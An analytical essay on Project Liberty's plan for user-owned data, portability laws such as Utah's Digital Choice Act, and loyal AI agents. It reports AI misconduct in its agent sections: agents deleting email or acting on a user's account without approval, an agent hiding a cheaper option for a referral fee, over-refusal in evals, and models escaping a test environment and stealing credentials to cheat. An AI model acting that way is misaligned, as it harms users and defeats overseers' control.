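In his summary of the book, McCourt describes AI mainly as a threat that will entrench the platforms. By October 2025 he was also describing it as an opportunity. He told the conference that technology is much easier to redirect while it is changing, and that the shift to an "agentic web", where AI agents do things online on people's behalf, had created a brief chance to do so. He made a similar case at the Munich Security Conference in GZERO Media's *Can we rebuild the Internet for democracy?* (2026), calling this a rare moment to rethink the internet's architecture.

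Both can be true, since a technology may be easy to shape early and hard to shape later. But McCourt doesn't say in any of these statements what would show that it was too late to shape AI, so it is hard to know how anyone could prove him wrong.

Smartphones offer a partial test. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, recount that the early iPhone and Android systems left users' data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google gave people direct control over what they shared only after several years, a string of privacy scandals and action by the Federal Trade Commission. They conclude that protections for AI agents will be easier to build now than after companies come to depend on not having them. That seems right, though Apple and Google did change course years after their systems had become entrenched.

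Assistants may also be easier to leave than social networks. Maya can't move her friends off Facebook by herself, but she can change assistants alone. She would miss the old assistant's memory of her. Project Liberty's *Is AI working for you (or are you working for it)?* likens this to "a relationship that's hard to leave", then describes an easy way to leave. Anthropic lets people ask their current assistant to write down everything it knows about them and paste the answer into Claude. The old company keeps its copy unless the user deletes it, and the old assistant might leave things out. Even so, people can already move this much of their data without DSNP.

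The same newsletter asks whether people who move from OpenAI to Anthropic have regained any power, when so few companies make the most advanced models. The question applies to portability in general.

### Agents that owe their users loyalty

Being able to switch agents doesn't make any of them trustworthy. In a February article for Politico, *Personal data is the new battleground for democracy*, McCourt (2026) warned that AI systems now act on information "often with minimal oversight and inadequate alignment safeguards". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) His example was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people were giving sweeping permissions. He called for open-source, transparent AI governed by the public sector and civil society.

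OpenClaw is an awkward example for him because it is already open-source. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that its makers designed it without safety guardrails. They describe a security researcher at Meta who told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted them without waiting. She had as much control over her data as anyone could want, but that did not stop the agent from acting against her instructions.

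One of the most widely used open protocols for agents is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in November 2024 to connect AI systems to outside data and tools. It launched without a built-in way to check what an agent had permission to do, and such checks are still optional. Neither it nor its main rivals restrict the commercial use of data that agents collect or require agents to be loyal to the user, so an open protocol does not necessarily include the protections McCourt wants.

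GZERO Media introduced McCourt's Munich interview by asking whether "sovereign AI agents" could act as fiduciaries for individuals, as lawyers do for their clients. Legal scholars had earlier proposed treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, but the idea never became law. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that it failed because platforms have no defined purpose, and because users don't really delegate anything to them or depend on them in the way the law requires. An agent that someone asks to book a doctor's appointment seems to fit the idea much better.

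Suppose Maya's knee hurts and she asks an AI agent to find a specialist. Strong data rights would let her share her insurance details and knee scans with the agent but withhold her psychiatric records, forbid its maker to use any of her data for advertising, and take the scans to a different agent next time.

DSNP doesn't hold medical records, but its delegations resemble the permissions agents need. At present an agent logs in with its user's own credentials, so a clinic can't tell the agent from the user or refuse a request that goes beyond what the user allowed. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend permissions that cover a single task and soon expire. But DSNP's delegations are public, so anyone could see that Maya's number had authorized an agent for, say, cancer patients.

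Suppose the agent finds two specialists for Maya. One can see her on Tuesday for $180. The other charges $320, has no openings for three weeks, and belongs to a chain that pays the agent's maker for referrals. The agent books the second and never mentions the first. Owning her data doesn't protect Maya here, because the agent used only the data she allowed it to use.

Under the Stanford proposal, a duty of loyalty would require the companies that develop and deploy the agent to disclose the referral fee and would bar them from steering Maya to the chain against her interests. They could use her data only for her request unless she agreed to more, and they would need her consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty falls on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

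Working out which company is at fault could still be difficult. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that an agent's trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and user all shape what it does. If the agent booked an appointment for the wrong knee, Maya might not know whether to blame the model, the app or the clinic's booking tool.

An agent can also be careless without being disloyal. Grantham-Philips describes Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb had put Muse in charge of the listing himself, but he needed an agent with better judgment.

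An agent can also be too cautious. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tested an AI agent on 47 scenarios for Stanford's Loyal Agents initiative. Sometimes the model failed by refusing requests within its authority, citing concerns about permission that the scenario gave it no reason to have. If Maya's agent refused to tell the clinic her date of birth, she wouldn't get her knee seen to.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone does

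McCourt and Casey's argument about data concerns who controls AI. Many AI researchers also worry that AI systems could escape human control. That is a separate problem, because a company could use an obedient AI to manipulate its customers, and an AI trained only on data that people had willingly sold could still be impossible to control.

Something like the latter has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe this episode and cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases. Better data rights wouldn't have prevented the break-in or the unauthorized actions in the report.

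The opening chapter's warning that we can use AI's power for good "or we can succumb to it" could apply to either worry. McCourt has since taken up both. In his Politico article, he complains of "even less human control", and Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists Project Liberty among the supporters of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* from March 2026. The declaration calls for an off-switch in powerful AI systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

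Keeping AI open can conflict with being able to shut it down. Open-source AI keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, but once people have downloaded a powerful model, nobody can recall or switch off every copy. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which McCourt co-founded with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and others, plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". It will have to decide how open a powerful model can be if someone must always be able to turn it off.

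## What citizens, builders and governments are asked to do

McCourt and Casey model their campaign on the American founding, and especially on Thomas Paine. In his pamphlet *Common Sense* (1776), Paine told the colonists to leave the British monarchy instead of asking it for better treatment. McCourt and Casey make the same argument about platforms. In their article for *Time*, they quote the designer Buckminster Fuller's advice to "build a new model that makes the existing model obsolete".

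"Our Biggest Fight" also praises what followed American independence, which it calls the "American Project", meaning the rules, social norms and institutions that let the country grow and correct itself. It acknowledges slavery and praises the country for moving from "one white man, one vote" to "one person, one vote". It calls for the internet to have fixed principles, with rules built on them that people keep revising.

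The comparison with the American Revolution explains why McCourt wants a new network rather than a better Facebook, but it is less useful as a guide to getting people onto one. A shopkeeper in Philadelphia and his neighbors became American citizens without moving house, whereas someone who joins a new social network leaves their contacts behind unless they join too. Most of the difficulty is getting enough people to switch. Jackson and Barone (2024), in *Alumnus, founding donor of McCourt on how to 'fix the internet'*, report that McCourt told an audience at Georgetown University that people can fix the internet "if we have enough of us".

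The book's middle chapters cover what it calls the four Rs. Project Liberty's *Just released* (2024), an email sent on publication day, explains them. Rights are personhood, data rights and the protocols to support them. Responsibilities concern the social contract online and how people can reclaim their social graphs. Rewards are the economic models that would replace today's, and rules are democratic governance and accountability. These headings are organized more by topic than by who should act. A data right, for example, needs a developer to build an app that respects it and a court that will hear a complaint when a company violates it.

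McCourt and Casey ask citizens to demand change and then move to a redesigned internet. In their Time article, they call for "popular participation" because they see the overhaul as a social and political project that engineers can't carry out alone.

McCourt asks builders to create apps that accept their users' terms. Today Maya clicks "agree" on a contract that the company wrote. McCourt told Confino that on the new internet users would write the terms, and a company that wanted their information for advertising would have to agree to them. But if Maya forbids targeted advertising, a company that depends on it for revenue can refuse to serve her, so she has bargaining power only when other companies want her as a user.

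McCourt wants governments to enforce people's rights over their data and help them recover the data companies already hold. He told Confino that a new system would solve the problem "moving forward", but that people should be able to get their "archival data" too.

### Can the plan do without regulation?

McCourt and Casey write in Time that new laws alone "won't cut it", since laws can't keep up with technology. According to The American Spectator, they doubt in their book that the government could dismantle Big Tech, and blame corruption, division and intellectual shortcomings. McCourt admires the founders but, according to the summary of his *Tech'ed Up* interview with Christoff, doesn't think a digital bill of rights is the answer either.

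McCourt and Casey sympathize with the parents behind the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress that would make platforms take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. By their argument, though, such a law would leave the data extraction model in place.

*Our Biggest Fight* gives the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its main example of failure, arguing that the law hasn't delivered because it left the internet's design alone. The argument has some merit, since a Facebook user who exercises the GDPR's right to move data has few places to take it. But this only shows that one law required too little. The EU's later Digital Markets Act does require a change of design, and it led WhatsApp to begin connecting with two small messaging apps in Europe in November 2025. WhatsApp had gone without such connections for years, even though open messaging protocols were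 freely available.

The plan depends on law where platforms are unwilling to cooperate. Facebook has no commercial reason to hand over ten years of Maya's posts, and DSNP can't make an app erase its copies. The American Project also consists largely of law. The country reached "one person, one vote" through constitutional amendments, court rulings and the Voting Rights Act, not through voluntary adoption of better voting technology.

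The American Spectator says McCourt and Casey want the government to provide a legal enforcement mechanism. But McCourt expects governments to follow businesses' lead, though the campaign's biggest opportunities since the book came out have come from legislation.

### Why it is hard to move alone

Social networks have strong network effects, which means that a service becomes more useful to each person as more people join. Suppose Maya has 150 contacts on Facebook and moves to a service that 1 percent of people use. If her contacts are typical, the number she should expect to find there is:

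150 × 0.01 = 1.5

So she will probably find one or two of them, though there is about a 22 percent chance that she finds none (0.99 to the power of 150 is about 0.22). In reality, friends tend to join things together, which makes her more likely to find either many of them or none.

Portability lets Maya bring a file with all 150 names to the new service, but she can still reach only the one or two people who use it. If the services are interoperable, Facebook and the new service pass posts and messages back and forth, so she can reach all 150 on her first day without anyone else having to move. She can then choose a service because she likes its feed or its terms, and its size matters much less.

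The American Spectator's reviewer, who admires the book, notes that McCourt and Casey admit a network's value comes from "the size of its user base" but "gloss over" how to persuade billions of people to switch. This is a strong objection, because unless Facebook adopts DSNP, people who switch will find few of their friends on the new network.

Stout (2026), in *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending*, denies that people are stuck on one service. Most already use several and keep them separate on purpose, since a person may want to be anonymous on Reddit and respectable on LinkedIn. He also thinks posts lose their meaning when moved to another service. A joke from a Reddit thread would make little sense in a LinkedIn feed, whereas a phone call is the same on any network.

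Using several services makes it easier to join a new one, and TikTok grew that way. But it doesn't help Maya leave Facebook, because her cousins are still there. Stout's evidence from other countries is more worrying for McCourt. Stout cites research that found China's mandatory interoperability brought "very limited convenience to consumers" and benefited other large platforms more than small newcomers. If Facebook had to interoperate with other services, TikTok might gain more than a DSNP app would.

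### MeWe, TikTok and a reorganization

Project Liberty first tried to solve the problem by recruiting a network that already had users. In 2022 MeWe, a social network that advertises its respect for privacy and then had about 20 million registered users, announced that it would move to Frequency, DSNP's blockchain. According to Zuckerman, McCourt told a conference in October 2025 that 14 million people were "using it" and that this left no question that the technology could scale, though McCourt granted that the number was small for the internet. BriefGlance's *Project Liberty Restructures to Reclaim Data Rights in the AI Era* (2026), which reads much like a press release, reports more than 16 million users by January 2026.

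Neither number comes with a count of active users, meaning people who open an app in a given month. Someone whose account moved to Frequency and then lost interest would presumably still be in the 16 million. Even if all 16 million came back daily, they would equal less than half of one percent of Meta's daily users. At that rate, Maya could expect to find fewer than one of her 150 contacts.

The figures suggest that Frequency can hold millions of identities, which is a real engineering result. They are much weaker evidence that people will leave a big platform for a small one, because MeWe's users stayed on the same app while it moved to Frequency.

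McCourt then tried to do the same with TikTok, a far larger app. In April 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or see it banned, and McCourt put together a bid, for which he said he had raised $20 billion. He told the 2025 conference that he wanted to move the app's users, who he said numbered 184 million, to a system without surveillance, and that TikTok itself was never the goal.

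McCourt's bid for TikTok was a clever response to network effects. Maya's friends on the app would all have moved at once, without doing anything, much as the colonists did. But TikTok was for sale only because of a law, and McCourt didn't get it. In January 2026 the US business went to a joint venture in which Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. McCourt had complained the previous October that the arrangement proposed at the time didn't comply with US law.

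Project Liberty reorganized the same month, along lines that roughly match the book's three groups. Project Liberty Labs builds the technology and plans commercial AI products. The Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit, works on research and policy, and an alliance of more than 175 organizations is supposed to rally public support. Joe Riley, the chief executive of Labs, is also the chief financial and operating officer of McCourt Global, the McCourt family's company. DSNP is an open standard, but its development remains closely tied to that company.

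### Utah's Digital Choice Act

The campaign's greatest success so far is Utah's Digital Choice Act, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2025 after the state House passed it 64 to 1. Project Liberty advised the Act's sponsors on the technology, according to *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America* (McBaine, 2025). McCourt attended the signing. Doug Fiefia, the Act's House sponsor, delayed its start to give companies time to update their platforms and suggest changes, Deseret News (2025) reported.

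The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) took effect on July 1, 2026. Social media companies must now give Utah users, on request, a copy of their data in a portable format, including their social graph. They must also run an interface, based on an open protocol, that lets users share their data with other services and keep it up to date. Companies don't have to hand over their algorithms or anything they have inferred about a user, such as a prediction that the user is about to break up with a partner.

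The Act doesn't require companies to use a particular protocol. The Ash Center's *Utah Digital Choice Act* names DSNP as one candidate, along with ActivityPub and the AT Protocol, and notes that Meta's Threads app already uses ActivityPub. The law could therefore fully succeed even if nobody adopts DSNP.

Lawmakers rewrote the Act before it took effect. In March 2026, John D. Johnson's substitute bill, the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), would have repealed it. The version of H.B. 408 that passed kept the Act but changed it substantially, and the new text replaces the current one on July 1, 2027.

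Several of the changes protect people other than the user. Under the 2025 text, Maya's social graph includes her friends' public comments on her posts. The new text excludes these comments and requires a company to get a friend's consent before sharing that friend's data as part of Maya's graph. Other changes help users directly. Maya will be able to share only part of her data, and companies will have to answer requests within five business days.

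Two changes favor the platforms. Companies will no longer have to offer rivals interfaces equivalent to those they use internally. The new text also states that nothing in the Act requires a company "to receive data", which the original left unclear.

Suppose Maya, who lives in Salt Lake City, moves to a small service in August 2027, and 30 of her 150 friends agree to let it have their Facebook posts. She can read those posts, but the Act doesn't require Facebook to show her replies to any of the 30. Only the one or two who have joined the new service are certain to see what she writes. McBaine compares the law to email, but email providers accept one another's messages. Maya's friends in Colorado have no rights under the Act, because it covers only people located in Utah.

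In February 2026, while the legislature was still considering H.B. 408, Stout argued that asking for everyone's consent would make interoperability practically impossible, since every interaction involves more than one person. That slightly overstates the problem, because Maya can take the friends who agree and leave the rest. He also feared that platforms would have to let in posts from services with weak moderation. The new text avoids most of that danger by dropping the half of interoperability that Maya needs most.

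His privacy objection still applies. Once Maya's data reaches the new service, that company's own privacy notice governs how the data is protected, and it may commit the company to little.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection must enforce the Act within its existing budget. It can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, which is too little to matter to Meta unless violations add up. If every affected user counted as a violation, a company that failed 10,000 people could be fined up to $25 million. By early December 2026, five months after the Act took effect, there appeared to be no public reports of fines under the Act or lawsuits challenging it.

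A lawsuit over Utah's Act seems plausible. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, has sued over other Utah laws on social media. In a letter opposing South Dakota's version of the Act, NetChoice (2026) argued that interoperability interfaces are "backdoors" that criminals could exploit, and that the mandate raises problems under the First Amendment and the Takings Clause, which stops the government from taking private property without paying for it. The takings argument bears directly on McCourt's central claim, because a judge who heard it might have to decide how much of what a platform holds is the company's property.

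The Act will at least still have a defender in the legislature. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia unseated a state senator this year, after the Trump administration helped defeat his separate bill on advanced AI.

### Other states

McBaine wrote in April 2025 that at least half a dozen states were interested in similar laws. So far only South Dakota has passed one. Its governor signed Senate Bill 111 on March 10, 2026, according to LegiScan's *SD SB111* (2026), four days after the date on NetChoice's letter asking for a veto. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 111* (2026) takes effect on July 1, 2027, and applies only to services with more than 100 million monthly users, which spares small newcomers the cost of complying. Users can choose a single export or one that updates at least daily. Like Utah's new text, the law doesn't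 require any service to import data.

Virginia came close to passing its bill, which cleared the state Senate 40 to 0. NetChoice testified against it, warning that it would expose private data to "unvetted services". A House committee then set the bill aside by 18 votes to 3, as BillTrack50's *VA SB85* (2025) records. In New Hampshire, a committee voted 16 to 0 against a similar bill.

Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat, sponsored California's bill and modeled it on the law in Republican Utah (Oxford, *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data*, 2026). The bill stalled in committee on May 14, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2169*, 2026). New York's bill was still in committee in April (FastDemocracy, *A 8963*, 2025), and South Carolina's went to a committee in February.

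The Virginia and California bills would also have covered AI, by letting people move their prompts and chat histories from one assistant to another. This is the portable "AI context" that McCourt wants. Stout objects that no standard format exists for moving a full history between models, and that a transcript is less useful to a model that didn't produce it. A standard could solve the first problem. The second seems exaggerated, since people already move one assistant's notes about them to another. Neither of the two laws that passed covers AI assistants.

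A federal law would cover all of Maya's American friends, wherever they live. Members of both parties have repeatedly introduced a bill, the ACCESS Act, that would require portability and interoperability between the major platforms. The Ash Center describes it as stalled in Congress.
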